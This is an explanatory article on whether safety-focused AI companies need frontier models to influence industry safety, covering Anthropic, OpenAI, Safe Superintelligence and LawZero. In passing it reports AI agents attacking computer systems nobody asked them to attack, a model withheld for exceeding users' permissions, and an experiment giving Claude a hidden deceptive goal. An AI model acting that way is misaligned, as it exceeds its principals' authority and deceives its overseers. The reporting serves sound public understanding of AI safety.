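# Does a safety-focused AI company need to be at the frontier? How such companies hope to reduce AI risk

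## What a safety-focused AI company is, and what being at the frontier means

A safety-focused AI company develops artificial intelligence and gives reducing the risks from AI as a main reason it exists. The term refers to a company's stated aim, whether or not its conduct matches. The risks usually include the misuse of AI models for cyberattacks or biological weapons, and the loss of human control over models that act with some independence. Anthropic, the San Francisco company that makes the Claude models, is the main example. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, began with a similar purpose, and several younger organisations have followed.

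Some of these companies also build the most capable models. The frontier is the set of most capable models at a given time, together with the companies that build them. A company that warns about a technology while advancing it has to explain how building it helps. This explanation is called a theory of change, an account of how an organisation expects its actions to bring about its goal. A safety-focused developer expects capable models to give it influence, and expects that influence to make AI safer across the industry, including at rival companies. People who agree about the dangers still disagree about whether influence depends on having the most capable models, and whether it justifies advancing the technology.

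### From OpenAI's charter to LawZero

OpenAI, then a non-profit, wrote in its 2015 founding announcement that once human-level AI came within reach, the world would need "a leading research institution" able to put a good outcome for all above its own interest. Its charter, which The Next Web covered on 10 April 2018 in *The AI company Elon Musk co-founded intends to create machines*, gave a fuller reason for wanting to lead. The charter concerns artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning highly autonomous systems that do most economically valuable work better than people. OpenAI wrote that to deal effectively with AGI's impact on society, it "must be on the cutting edge of AI capabilities", since "policy and safety advocacy alone would be insufficient".

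In the same charter, OpenAI promised to stop competing with another project and start assisting it if that project had good values, cared about safety, and came close to building AGI first. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance of success within two years. Leading was therefore a means to OpenAI's goal, and OpenAI would give up the lead if someone else could serve that goal better.

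Seven people who had worked at OpenAI, often in senior posts, launched Anthropic in 2021. Vox reported in July 2023 that they wanted a company that put safety first from the start. They still believed in being at the cutting edge, but gave a more specific reason. According to Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023), safety researchers need to work on frontier models. The founders also made Anthropic a public benefit corporation, a legal form that gives it some protection if shareholders sue it for failing to maximise profit.

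OpenAI meanwhile moved away from its early wording. *OpenAI changed its mission statement 6 times in 9 years* (Gioino, 2026) reports that the company dropped "safely" from its mission statement when it restructured into a for-profit company. In *Our principles*, its chief executive, Altman (2026), wrote that "No AI lab can ensure a good future alone" and did not argue that OpenAI needs to be at the cutting edge. The closest he came to the old promise to stop competing was to say he expects OpenAI will sometimes need to work with governments and other AGI developers on serious safety problems before going further. Mission statements are poor evidence of conduct, but if the label "safety-focused" depends on stated aims, OpenAI fits it less well in 2026 than it did in 2018.

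Ilya Sutskever, formerly OpenAI's chief scientist, founded Safe Superintelligence with Daniel Gross and Daniel Levy in June 2024, as Hetzner (2024) reported in Fortune. The company plans to make only one product, superintelligence, which means AI that surpasses people across a broad range of tasks. It says this plan shields it from short-term commercial pressure. It also intends to advance capabilities "as fast as possible" while keeping safety ahead, so it is still competing to build more capable AI. Investors have put in about $8 billion, according to Singh, in *What are AI neolabs and why are they betting on safe superintelligence?* The forecasting firm FutureSearch (2026) noted that the company had released no model, product or paper by 14 November 2026, so outsiders cannot tell how near the frontier it is.

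Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award winner and a pioneer of the methods behind modern AI, moved further from the frontier companies when he launched LawZero, a non-profit in Montreal, in June 2025. LawZero (2025) described its main project, Scientist AI, as non-agentic, meaning that it learns to understand the world and answer questions truthfully but does not act in the world. Other developers could use it to oversee their own, more active systems. This route is also expensive. Canada and Germany have committed C$300 million, according to BetaKit's *Yoshua Bengio's LawZero receives $300 million backing from Canada and Germany*, and LawZero will spend some of that on its own computing infrastructure. LawZero says it avoids market pressure, which in its view often favours fast deployment over safety.

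### Who is at the frontier in December 2026

A company's lead is how far ahead, in time, its best model is of its nearest rival's. At the end of 2026, leads are short. According to TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026), Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 on 9 November and Google released Gemini 4 Carbon on 10 November. OpenAI then released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, and Google released Gemini 4 Neon on 18 November.

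Which of them leads depends on the test. Hong (2026) reported in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that these two models hold the top two places on the research group Epoch AI's index, which combines many benchmarks. The benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis (2026) puts GPT-6.2 Astra second on its own index, narrowly behind Fable 5.2. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) pointed out in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* that Fable 5.2 is ahead only at its maximum setting, and that one step lower the top models tie at 62 points. GPT-6.2 Astra came first in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026), which tested recent models on 206 tasks from eleven fields, including chip design, biology and finance. TecAdmin noted that even Anthropic's own results table shows Gemini 4 Carbon beating Fable 5.2 by 53.9% to 51.4%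 on AutomationBench, a test of automated office workflows.

Below the top two, rankings change within weeks. In July 2026, Artificial Analysis scored Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot, within three points of the leading model at about a third of the cost per task. Kimi K3 is an open-weight model, meaning anyone can download its trained parameters, run it and study it. In early September, Artificial Analysis ranked the companies in the order Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta, SpaceXAI, Moonshot, Z.AI and Google. Google released Gemini 4 Carbon about two months later.

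Claims about "the leader" need to be read with the current race in mind. No company holds a long, undisputed lead, so we can learn more from recent years about how companies in the leading group differ from those outside it than about how first place differs from second. Companies that stay somewhat behind the group, by choice or otherwise, are usually called followers.

Public rankings also leave out unreleased models, so a company can be at the frontier even when its public models are behind. Anthropic trained the first version of Claude in the spring of 2022 and used it for safety research, but didn't release it to the public until the gap between Claude and the best public models had narrowed.

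### The safety tax and the counterfactual

A safety tax is what a company loses in money, speed or the usefulness of its product when it adopts a safety measure. For example, if a haulage firm fits speed limiters to its lorries, deliveries take longer and some customers go elsewhere.

Whether the firm makes the roads safer depends on the counterfactual, meaning what would have happened had it not existed or not competed. Its low accident rate does not settle this. If its loads would otherwise have gone in a rival's faster lorries, the firm prevents crashes. If its good service has led people to send goods they would not otherwise have sent, it has put extra lorries on the road, and even carefully driven lorries sometimes hit people.

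The tax takes several forms. In late September 2026, OpenAI withheld a model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because it did not reliably stay within the tasks and permissions users had given it. According to CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*, the company's head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, described a trade-off between keeping a model within scope and keeping it from giving up when a task gets difficult. OpenAI released the successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, about seven weeks later. A smaller but more constant form of the tax is safeguards blocking harmless requests by mistake. Anthropic reported about 55% fewer such blocks in Fable 5.2 than in the model before it, so engineering can reduce the tax.

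The counterfactual is harder to measure, because nobody can rerun the years since 2021 without Anthropic. Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), accepts it as the proper test in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, writing that the founding hope was to lower the overall risk from AI "compared to what it would be if we didn't exist". That comparison has to include acceleration, the amount by which a company's participation brings more capable AI forward in time. A company could make all its models safer than its rivals' and still fail Amodei's test if its presence made the whole field move faster.

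### Four channels of influence, and three claims about them

Safety-focused companies hope to exert influence through four channels: techniques, export, policy and information. They develop techniques that make AI models safer. They export a safety technique or practice by making it cheap and proven enough that other companies adopt it. They help shape the laws and standards that apply to every developer, and they tell governments and the public what advanced models can do and how they go wrong.

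Arguments about whether these channels require a place at the frontier often run together three claims that need different evidence.

One claim is that a frontier position is necessary. OpenAI's 2018 charter made this claim about influence on society in general. Anthropic's 2023 version is mainly about research, so it could be true even if organisations with no large models could still influence policy. It also leaves open whether safety researchers have to build a frontier model or only need good access to someone else's. The general version is so strong that one counterexample would refute it, such as an organisation that had plainly changed the law or its rivals' habits from far behind the frontier.

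A more modest claim is that a company has more influence at the frontier but still has some behind it. Amodei uses "Race to the Top" to mean competition in which one company's responsible practices press rivals to match them, and writes in a footnote that this still works for a company that is not in the lead, but "doesn't work quite as powerfully". OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* makes a similarly limited claim, that the company's best safety work, though not necessarily all of it, has come from working with its most capable models.

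Amodei's footnote makes a claim about degrees, so we should expect a follower to have some influence, and examples of such followers do little to refute the claim. The more important question is how much influence a company gains with each step towards the front, and which step adds the most. A company could let rivals get a few months ahead and lose very little influence if the large gain comes from joining the leading group, but it would lose much more if the gain comes from being first. The answer may well differ between channels of influence, since a legislator choosing whom to consult and an engineer choosing which technique to copy have different reasons to care about rank.

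The third claim is that taking part at all makes things worse. Bengio (2026) made a version of this claim in an open letter to employees of the frontier companies, published in the newsletter Transformer, urging those who truly put safety first to leave. Bengio argues that safety work inside the companies does not slow a dangerous race enough, partly because it sometimes conflicts with the companies' main goal of making the next model easier to ship. Bengio does not deny that these employees have influence where they are, and grants that insiders have far more information and resources than the public.

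Evidence that leading companies have more influence therefore does not refute Bengio's position. Amodei concedes that "being ahead also accelerates the field", and a company that made AI slightly safer but brought dangerous models forward by a year could leave the world worse off than if it had stayed out. Conversely, a company with modest influence does some good if its rivals would have moved just as fast without it. Bengio's position also doesn't require that outsiders can achieve much. Influence might require a place at the frontier even if taking that place does net harm, in which case a developer who cared about safety should stay out and accept having little influence.

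## The case that leading multiplies a company's influence

Amodei claims that other companies respond to a leader and that safety can spread through those responses, not that Anthropic's models could make the world safe by themselves. He gave his fullest account of how safety spreads in his November 2026 essay. Holden Karnofsky, who advises Anthropic on preparing for the risks of advanced AI, had given a more detailed account in July 2025, in the 80,000 Hours podcast interview *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer*.

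### Amodei's theory of change

Amodei joined the field in 2014, and within two years he was working on its risks and asking himself whether to be in it at all. His answer rests on the view that how dangerous AI turns out to be depends on the choices of the people who build it and the societies that govern it, rather than on a fixed chance of disaster. For example, whether someone can use a model for a cyberattack depends on what safeguards its developer added and how the developer tested them. If many organisations can build powerful AI anyway, the way they build it matters a great deal.

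Amodei's theory of change depends on good practices spreading, because one careful company does not by itself make other companies' models safer. He gives three ways this can happen. Other companies can adopt safety techniques that Anthropic publishes. Responsible practices attract talented people, which gives rivals a reason to adopt the same practices. Detailed public analyses of risk help society oversee the industry.

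The second of these relies on competition, which normally gives an AI company a reason to cut corners because a rival can avoid the safety tax. Amodei accepts that this race to the bottom is "very real". But he thinks job candidates, and sometimes customers and journalists, also reward responsible behaviour, and he describes recruits who tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's practices won them over. He compares these effects to Adam Smith's invisible hand. He calls them "in fact very strong", though people underestimate them because they happen in many places at once without anyone directing them. For the same reason, the claim is hard to check. When a rival tightens a policy, an outsider often can't tell whether the cause was Anthropic's example, a new law or a bad news story.

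In Amodei's "race to the top," the outcome depends on how other companies behave. He explicitly distinguishes this from rushing to build safe AI before someone else builds unsafe AI, where the outcome depends on who finishes first.

Many observers nevertheless think Anthropic is running the first kind of race. Jasmine Sun of The New York Times, quoted in The Week's *Anthropic*, wrote that Amodei believes survival depends on his company building superintelligence before less responsible competitors do. In *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy*, a critical essay on the forum LessWrong, CA23 (2026) infers a similar plan from the company's conduct, in which Anthropic would race to build the most capable AI it thinks it can control, then pause and use its lead to do safety research before going further.

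These two strategies need different kinds of lead. A company that plans to stop and do months of safety research needs to be months ahead, and CA23 expects Anthropic's lead to be less than one month. A company that wants rivals to copy its practices needs only enough standing for them to notice, so a short lead is much less of a problem for the strategy Amodei describes. But he also writes in the same essay that authoritarian states must not be allowed to build AI first, which is a reason for some democratic country to lead, though not necessarily for Anthropic to.

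Two months earlier, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) had described the strategy as a "middle way". It argued that building AI too fast is reckless, but that if careful people refuse to build it, the world loses its benefits or authoritarian powers end up with it. Anthropic therefore set out to show that a company can build carefully and also succeed commercially. This gives it a reason to compete that is unrelated to research, because if a careful company went bankrupt, its rivals would conclude that they can't afford to be careful.

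The September essay also shows where Amodei expects the strategy to stop working. AI had begun to speed up its own development, and a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack. Amodei concluded that the industry needed to slow its capability gains. Anthropic could give outside evaluators nearly the same access as an employee on its own, but the rest of his plan requires companies to coordinate, with legal help from governments, and then governments to coordinate with each other. Example and market pressure may persuade a rival to copy a safeguard that requires little sacrifice, but Amodei does not rely on them to make a rival slow down.

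### How much depends on being first

Amodei concedes that being ahead speeds up the field, but says a leading company also pulls its rivals upward with more force. Both effects occur because rivals respond to a leader. An executive who studies a competitor closely enough to copy its safeguards will study its new capabilities too. On these grounds, thezvi objects in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Anthropic draws other companies into a race to superintelligence as well as a race to the top. thezvi argues that this is a bad tradeoff if even the best practice in the industry is far from good enough. Karnofsky thinks the extra speed is small, because most rivals would race in any case. The case for leading depends on which effect is larger. Amodei says Anthropic's record vindicates the strategy overall, but he doesn't estimate the size of either effect.

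In his footnote to that passage, he first corrects "a common assumption" that a race to the top works only for the company in front. People connected with Anthropic have helped spread that assumption, as an exchange in October 2026 showed.

In a reply on 21 October, which thezvi reprinted in full, Amodei wrote that the forces behind the race to the top are "hugely more effective" when the company relying on them is at the frontier, and that he had learned this repeatedly. He was answering Nathan Calvin, chief strategy officer of the advocacy group Encode AI, who had criticised Anthropic two days earlier for its response to an outcry over a draft AI bill that it had shared with Congress. *I take responsibility* (Constantin, 2026) reported Amodei's claim as being that the strategy *only* works at the frontier, which is stronger than what he wrote.

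When Amodei said "hugely more effective" in October, he was comparing companies at the frontier with companies that are not there. His "not quite as powerfully" in November came from comparing the leading company with the others. A company can be third and still be at the frontier. Both statements hold if a company gains most of its influence by joining the leading group and only a little more by coming first.

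If that is what Amodei means, his theory gives Anthropic a strong reason to stay in the leading group and a much weaker one to fight for first place. A company is also most likely to speed up the field when it fights for first place, since rivals have to beat each new best model. As thezvi pointed out, by Amodei's own admission a company can race to the top from second or joint first place.

Calvin's criticism included a list of nine things Anthropic had done, among them a much stronger statement that "you can't do safety from second place". As thezvi gives the list, Calvin attributes the remark to Anthropic and places it after the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, but doesn't identify the speaker or the occasion. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, the accord is a voluntary agreement on internal controls, outside audits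 and board oversight that President Trump and executives of six companies, including Amodei, signed on 29 September 2026.

Trump had used nearly the same words that day, saying that the AI race between the United States and China would have a winner and a loser and no "second place", according to Associated Press' *Trump vows to never ‘stifle’ AI as leading executives urge caution* (2026). If the person at Anthropic was echoing Trump, the remark may have been about countries rather than companies, but Calvin's list does not make this clear. Amodei took responsibility for the remark and two other items, and agreed that they "could have been handled better", which might refer to the wording or the idea. Taken literally, the remark is incompatible with his November footnote.

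Anthropic made a similar argument in February 2026, when it revised its Responsible Scaling Policy, which links dangerous capabilities to the safeguards they require. In the new text, quoted in Futurism's *Anthropic Drops Its Huge Safety Pledge*, Anthropic wrote that if one developer paused while others went ahead with weak protections, the least careful companies would set the pace and "responsible developers would lose their ability to do safety research". On those grounds, it dropped its earlier commitment to stop training a model if it could not guarantee adequate safeguards.

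If a company expects to lose only some of its influence by falling behind, it can weigh that loss against the danger of continuing, and may decide to wait three months. But if it expects to lose its whole ability to do safety work, it will find that almost no danger justifies waiting. Amodei's footnote supports the view that the loss would be partial, while the wording of the February policy comes close to implying that it would be total.

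### Karnofsky's three models

Karnofsky co-founded the grant-maker Open Philanthropy and joined Anthropic in early 2025. In the interview with 80,000 Hours, he disclosed that he is married to Anthropic's president and co-founder. The host, Rob Wiblin, put the couple's stake at tens of millions of dollars, and conceivably hundreds of millions. Karnofsky said he has never cared about money, but he called concern about the stake legitimate and said listeners shouldn't take people inside AI companies at their word.

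Amodei, as a founder and chief executive, has at least as direct an interest. He published his essay the same month Anthropic raised $81 billion by selling shares to the public. According to The Week, nearly all of its 5,300 employees were millionaires after the sale. The belief that influence grows with market position suits people who own part of the company. It may still be true, but when Amodei calls an effect very strong and outsiders can't observe it, his word should count for less than evidence they can check.

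Even CA23, which considers Anthropic's strategy deeply flawed, grants that commercial success is extremely useful for influencing policy and that Anthropic has probably improved some of its competitors' safety practices.

Karnofsky describes three models of how a frontier company can reduce risk beyond its own products. The one he finds most exciting is to develop a risk-reducing measure until it takes so few resources that a competitive company can adopt it without falling behind. He expects a new idea to fail in many ways when a company first tries it, and to take more resources than anyone thought, and the people who proposed it then fix the failures one by one. His example is Constitutional Classifiers, Anthropic's filters against jailbreaks, which are tricks for getting a model to ignore its safeguards. He says Anthropic had to work hard to make the filters function at all, and even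 harder to make them efficient and practical enough for other companies.

Karnofsky compares this with a farm animal welfare campaign that Open Philanthropy funded. Campaigners asked grocers and fast-food chains to pledge to sell only cage-free eggs. Many agreed quickly because the change cost them little, and Karnofsky thinks perhaps half or more kept their word. The comparison poses a difficulty for the view that position matters, since the campaigners succeeded from outside the industry with an inexpensive request and some bad publicity. Karnofsky replies that AI is different because nobody yet knows what to ask for. More of the work is finding practical measures, which he thinks is easier inside a company that can try them.

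The second model is a general race to the top. A company that looks responsible gains recruits or other advantages, and its rivals compete with it on responsibility. They may then come up with safety improvements that Anthropic never thought of.

In the third model, the company informs the world by publishing what it learns about how its models behave in tests and how people use them. Anthropic's Clio system, for instance, finds trends in how people use Claude while protecting their privacy. This information can help even if rivals copy nothing. Karnofsky also expects it to matter for law, because he thinks new evidence, such as an incident that makes a risk concrete, is more likely to create political will than further statements from worried people.

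Karnofsky gives two answers about how much these models depend on a company's rank. At one point he says that some ways of reducing risk are open only to a competitive frontier company. After describing all three models, he makes the weaker claim that a company is in a "much better position" to pursue them if it has "the most powerful and/or most popular models". The weaker claim matches Amodei's footnote. It also fits better with Karnofsky's remarks elsewhere in the interview that other organisations do excellent safety work and that non-profits have the advantage of neutrality, which companies lack.

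The words "and/or most popular" also matter. Capability and popularity often go together, but a company could have the best model and few customers, or a slightly weaker model that hundreds of millions of people use. The company would learn more from Clio in the second case.

### Whether one careful company makes a difference

Wiblin asked Karnofsky, as a sceptic might, whether Anthropic will make any difference. Even if it develops good techniques and several companies copy them, the least careful company at the frontier might still decide the outcome by building an AI that escapes control and that no other model is strong enough to stop. Someone who wants help with a biological weapon can also try one model after another until one provides it.

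Karnofsky accepted most of this. He told 80,000 Hours that the worry is "totally true if there's no exporting", because he expects at least a couple of other companies to have models about as good as Anthropic's. So by his account, most of the benefit comes from how rivals and regulators respond to Anthropic, and only a small part comes from Anthropic's own models being safe.

He then argued that precautions could help even if not every company took them. He imagined that the three most successful companies take moderate precautions, a second group some way behind takes fewer, and a third takes none. The first group's models would do most of the work in the economy, and people could use them to detect and stop dangerous AI from the other two groups. He compared this to policing, where officers have to obey rules that criminals ignore but still keep order in most societies because they have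 more resources. He thinks such a world should have a better than even chance of ending well.

This argument works only if the careful companies are ahead of the careless ones. Karnofsky says he hopes the less responsible companies are behind, "because if they're not, then we do have a problem". It doesn't matter which careful company is first, as long as they are ahead as a group. If Anthropic were fourth and had persuaded the top three to adopt its safeguards, his condition would still be met.

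The comparison with the police is weakest for biological weapons. A criminal gang with a hundredth of the police's resources can't take over a country, but a small group with one model that complies with its requests might start a pandemic. Safeguards at nine companies out of ten might therefore give much less than nine-tenths of the protection. Karnofsky agrees that biology probably has the worst imbalance between attack and defence, though he notes that no one has yet caused a catastrophe this way. Wiblin adds a second case, in which a reckless company pulls far ahead before anyone else can react.

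### What has to be true for position to matter

Amodei and Karnofsky both describe several routes to influence, and being near the frontier helps with each for a different reason. The table lists what each route requires. It splits export, in which rivals adopt a company's measures, into two routes, since a rival may adopt a measure because it costs little or to compete for recruits.

| Channel | How a place near the front should help | What has to be true |
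|---|---|---|
| Techniques | The company can study new behaviour in the newest models. | Important problems appear first in the most capable models, and outside researchers can't get good enough access to them. |
| Export of cheap measures | The company can show that a measure works in a product that competes with the best. | Rivals would doubt the same measure if a weaker company or a university had tested it. |
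| Export through reputation | Rivals lose recruits and customers to a company that looks responsible. | Recruits and customers care about responsibility, but would not consider a company far behind. |
| Policy | Officials listen to a company with strong models and large revenues. | Officials give rank more weight than expertise or neutrality, and the company asks for rules that reduce risk. |
| Information | The company sees dangerous behaviour and misuse early. | The company publishes what it finds, people believe it, and nobody else would have found it as soon. |

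Developing safety techniques may require a powerful model without requiring the most powerful one. Amodei told TIME's *Inside Anthropic* in 2024 that the nature of the dangers is "an empirical question", and that answering it means building and studying powerful systems. Vox's *The $1 billion gamble to ensure AI doesn't destroy humanity* described one such experiment that Anthropic was planning in 2023. Researchers wanted to give a version of Claude a hidden goal, to use the word "paperclip" as often as possible, and then see whether standard training would remove the deception. They needed a model capable of deceiving people and control over its training, but not obviously a better model than everyone else's.

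Karnofsky's favourite model implies that the less burdensome a company makes a safety measure, the less its own rank should affect whether others adopt it. If a filter adds almost no burden and blocks most attacks, a rival has good reason to use it whoever invented it. Rank should matter more for burdensome measures, because a rival may want to see a successful competitor bear the burden first. Rank may also matter earlier, while the company is still finding out how much the measure burdens a product that has to win customers.

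The White House accord offers a little evidence about influence on policy. According to Infosecurity Magazine, the signatories came from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia. They can't all have been leading the field, and Nvidia was included mainly because it supplies the others. Size seems to have mattered more than rank in getting a company included. Inclusion was a modest achievement, since the accord creates no legal duties.

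Leading may even make a company less credible as a source of information. The developer of the most capable model often has the best view of what such models do, but it also has the most to gain if people believe they are powerful and the most to lose if people believe they are unsafe. Non-profits have less impressive models, as Karnofsky says, but they are neutral, and an official who has to decide whether a warning is a sales pitch may find that neutrality more useful than a better model.

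## The case that influence does not require leading

In *AI #189* (October 2026), Mowshowitz headed a passage on regulation "You can do safety from second place", reversing the remark that Calvin had attributed to Anthropic. People who share this view propose different alternatives to leading. A company could deliberately stay just behind the best models. Safety-minded people could take jobs at less careful companies instead of gathering at the most careful one. Or an organisation could build no frontier models and try to influence the companies that do.

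### Staying close behind

Amodei once described a strategy for Anthropic that was close to a follower's. In an early interview on the Future of Life Institute's podcast, he said the company should do its safety work on models "reasonably close to state of the art", without "racing ahead", building models far bigger than anyone else's or stirring up hype. In 2023 he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that Anthropic had not caused "the big acceleration" around the start of that year, just after ChatGPT came out, but had done "a lot of things to stay on the frontier" once it happened.

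The strategy relies on the difference between training a model and releasing it. Researchers need a capable model to study, but rivals react mostly to released products. A company could therefore train a model as good as anyone's, study it in private, and release it only after a rival had released something equally good. Its researchers would lose little, and its rivals would have no new product to beat. Anthropic did roughly this with the first version of Claude in 2022.

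In 2023, Altman tried to remove Helen Toner from OpenAI's board after she co-wrote a paper that contrasted Anthropic's restraint with OpenAI's conduct. Anthropic's example had reached the head of the leading company even though Anthropic was behind. But it annoyed Altman rather than persuading him.

Several people believed that Anthropic had promised to keep behaving this way. Dustin Moskovitz, a Facebook co-founder and early Anthropic investor, thought the company had an explicit policy of not advancing the frontier. Nishad Singh, a former executive at FTX, which also invested early, reportedly had the same impression. The writer known as Gwern, who talked to Amodei in October 2022, remembered a more detailed policy, under which Anthropic would invest heavily and build models at or beyond the frontier for research, but would sell only the second-best and wait for someone else to raise the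 standard. Claude 2 was consistent with that policy, since it was clearly weaker than OpenAI's GPT-4.

In March 2024 Anthropic released Claude 3 and announced that it outperformed its peers. Some readers on the forum LessWrong accused the company of breaking a promise not to advance the state of the art. Others replied that Claude 3 had only about caught up with GPT-4, which was a year old, and that nobody could point to a written promise. One Anthropic employee recalled looking into the company's strategy before joining and never getting the impression that it had ruled out advancing the state of the art. Other employees said the company had in practice been trying to hold back, but they did not describe this as a commitment.

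A leaked pitch to investors makes the dispute harder to resolve in Anthropic's favour. It predicted that the companies with the best models of 2025 and 2026 would be "too far ahead for anyone to catch up". Gwern thought this could be consistent with the policy he remembered, because a company can be far ahead of newcomers while releasing nothing better than its main rival's product. But that reading requires "anyone" to exclude OpenAI, and it would be strange to expect investors to understand it that way.

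The evidence is consistent with Anthropic having really intended to hold back at first, but never making that intention binding and dropping it around the time ChatGPT set off a race, without clearly saying so. Its 2023 Responsible Scaling Policy tied further scaling to safeguards and did not mention staying behind other companies. Nobody has published a record of the private conversations, so outsiders can't tell whether Amodei failed to keep a promise or his listeners read too much into what he said. Either way, Anthropic gained goodwill from funders and recruits who believed it would hold back.

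This history shows a weakness in the strategy of following. A follower reduces the pressure to race only if its rivals believe it will keep following, and an unwritten intention gives them no reason to believe that. A follower two months behind may also worry the leader nearly as much as an equal would.

### Whether a weaker model can pay its way

A company that stays behind the frontier also has to bring in enough money to survive. One commenter on LessWrong argued that Anthropic could deliberately stay a little behind and compete by making its products more pleasant to use, and guessed that a model 25% worse would not be much less profitable. Another commenter suggested turning the disagreement into a forecast of how much less money Anthropic could raise if it released each model a given number of months after OpenAI.

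Gwern gave an economic reason to think second place is safe. The market for the best models might settle into two companies, as the processor market did with Intel and AMD. A newcomer would have to spend perhaps $10 billion to challenge them, and the two incumbents could respond by cutting prices or releasing improvements they had been saving. This helps a company in second place but not one in fourth, which is in the same position as the newcomer.

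The year 2026 provides a partial test. Anthropic had models in its most capable class, Mythos, in February, but did not make them generally available until June, when it had stronger safeguards against their use in cyberattacks. Amodei estimated that this delay probably sacrificed "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead", in his reply to Calvin, which Mowshowitz reprinted in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*. Yet in the second quarter, when most customers still couldn't use those models, Anthropic took in more than OpenAI for the first time, $11.6 billion against $6.7 billion, according to Gulf News' *OpenAI launches GPT-6.1 Sol at one-fifth the price after scrapping Astra upgrade*.

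So a company can hold back its best model for months and still grow. But if Anthropic really was several months ahead, it could do this while still offering customers models at least as good as its rivals'. A company selling a model that is visibly 25% worse is in a much harder position.

Later revenue figures suggest that customers do pay for the newest models. Mowshowitz's *AI #190* reports that Anthropic's revenue rose to $16.8 billion in the third quarter, about 45% more than in the quarter before. Growth picked up again after the company released Claude Opus 5.5 in late September, according to his *AI #192*. Revenue was already climbing fast before either release, so these figures can't show how much of the growth came from better models.

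Costs are a bigger problem for a follower than lost sales. OpenAI, one of the leaders, had an operating loss of $12.3 billion in the second quarter, counting shares paid to staff. A company that trained models almost as large and charged less for them would need very patient investors. It would also have to compete with the leaders' own cheaper models for buyers content with a slightly weaker one. Gulf News reported that OpenAI priced its mid-range GPT-6.1 Sol at a fifth of the price of its flagship.

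Google can recover from a weak release more easily because its other businesses bring in money. Mowshowitz judged its Gemini 4 Argon a good model "But Not Fully Frontier", and about two weeks later Google announced a much stronger one. A company that depends on selling AI models may find such a recovery harder.

Investors will accept some delay. Anthropic warned in its prospectus that safety measures "could slow our capability gains relative to competitors", as quoted in Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*. When the company announced in late November that it would start training its next model at least six weeks late, its shares rose about 7% that morning. Funds that track a share index had to buy the stock the same day, so the rise proves little, but investors showed no sign of panic.

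Staff may be less patient than shareholders with a company that trails the frontier. Karnofsky told 80,000 Hours that if Anthropic dropped out of the race, rivals would welcome it partly because they could then hire more of the people who want to be at the frontier and win. Commenters on LessWrong cite Elon Musk's xAI, which they estimate is three to seven months behind and which has lost all eleven of Musk's co-founders. It isn't clear whether the departures were a cause or a result of xAI falling behind. But a company behind the frontier could keep the responsible practices that Amodei credits with attracting recruits.

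This evidence suggests that a company can release models late without serious harm, but one that depends on sales probably can't fall behind in training them for long. A workable follower would therefore be a frontier company that holds back some of what it has. It wouldn't need to be first, but it would still need nearly as much computing power, money and staff as a company that did.

### Working inside a less careful company

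Safety researchers could also influence other companies by joining them. Another company will use what Anthropic invents only if someone there understands it and argues for it. A researcher may also have more effect as the tenth person working on safety at a company than as the five-hundredth.

Wiblin put this case to Karnofsky in the 80,000 Hours interview. He said Anthropic had already hired many people who worry about AI risk, so perhaps the next one should join the most reckless company where they could still be happy and productive. They could notice dangerous decisions there and press for the least burdensome safety measures. Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research, an independent AI safety organisation, had made a related argument in the post *Ten people on the inside*. As Karnofsky summarised it, even a handful of safety-minded employees could greatly change how their company behaves.

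Karnofsky called this a legitimate model but gave several reasons for most people not to follow it. People often do better work among colleagues who share their aims. A new safety hire may also add less than it seems. Most companies want somebody working on safety and move people over from capabilities work when safety staff leave, so the new hire may just free one of those people to go back to making models more powerful. And if more than half of the best safety people went to the worst companies, being careful would stop helping a company recruit, and the race to the top would reverse.

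Karnofsky's rule of thumb is that eight or nine out of ten people should go to the most responsible company they can think of, and one or two should go elsewhere. He said that people who had joined a company because it "needs me more" mostly seemed disappointed afterward. Their disappointment is weak evidence, since someone can be miserable in a job and still influence the company. Karnofsky also works for the company that would gain most if people took his advice.

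Wiblin preferred to reverse the order, first making sure that every project had at least a few people able to raise concerns, and only then letting everyone else go where they would thrive. The two positions lead to similar results if there are enough safety-minded people. If five less careful companies each needed ten, then under Karnofsky's rule they would have them once between 250 and 500 safety-minded people had taken jobs. With 50 people in total, each company would get only one or two.

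Others doubt that insiders at a careless company can do safety work at all. In 80,000 Hours' *Zvi Mowshowitz on sleeping on sleeper agents*, Mowshowitz advised people worried about extinction to join only a company they judged to be doing legitimate safety work, and only in a role that would not advance capabilities. *Akash's Shortform*, written when several people were leaving OpenAI, argued that employees unsure whether they were making much difference should generally move to government work or to explaining the risks to governments. A reply warned of "evaporative cooling", meaning that if the people most concerned about safety leave first, those who remain are less concerned on average, and eventually almost nobody inside the companies is serious about safety.

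A company can also dismiss an inside group. In October 2026 OpenAI fired three safety researchers and, according to Mowshowitz, gave no good explanation. Ten people can do a lot if executives listen to them, but the reckless companies that most need such a group may also be the quickest to get rid of it. This approach probably works best at companies with ordinary commercial motives and no settled hostility to safety work.

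### Organisations that build no frontier models

Bengio's LawZero tries to be useful to the frontier companies without competing with them. Its Scientist AI would work as a guardrail for other developers' AI agents. Before an agent took an action, Scientist AI would estimate the probability that the action would cause harm, and the system would block it if the probability was too high. LawZero would not need customers for a chatbot, and a developer could add the check without replacing its own model.

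But a guardrail has to be capable enough to assess what it is checking, and Bengio has said that it must be at least as smart as the agent it oversees. If so, LawZero will need very capable models even if it stays out of the race to sell products. Its C$300 million from Canada and Germany is less than Anthropic now earns in two days. LawZero could save much of the cost by starting from open-weight models. Even then, the agent's developer would have to choose to install the guardrail and tolerate the actions it wrongly blocked.

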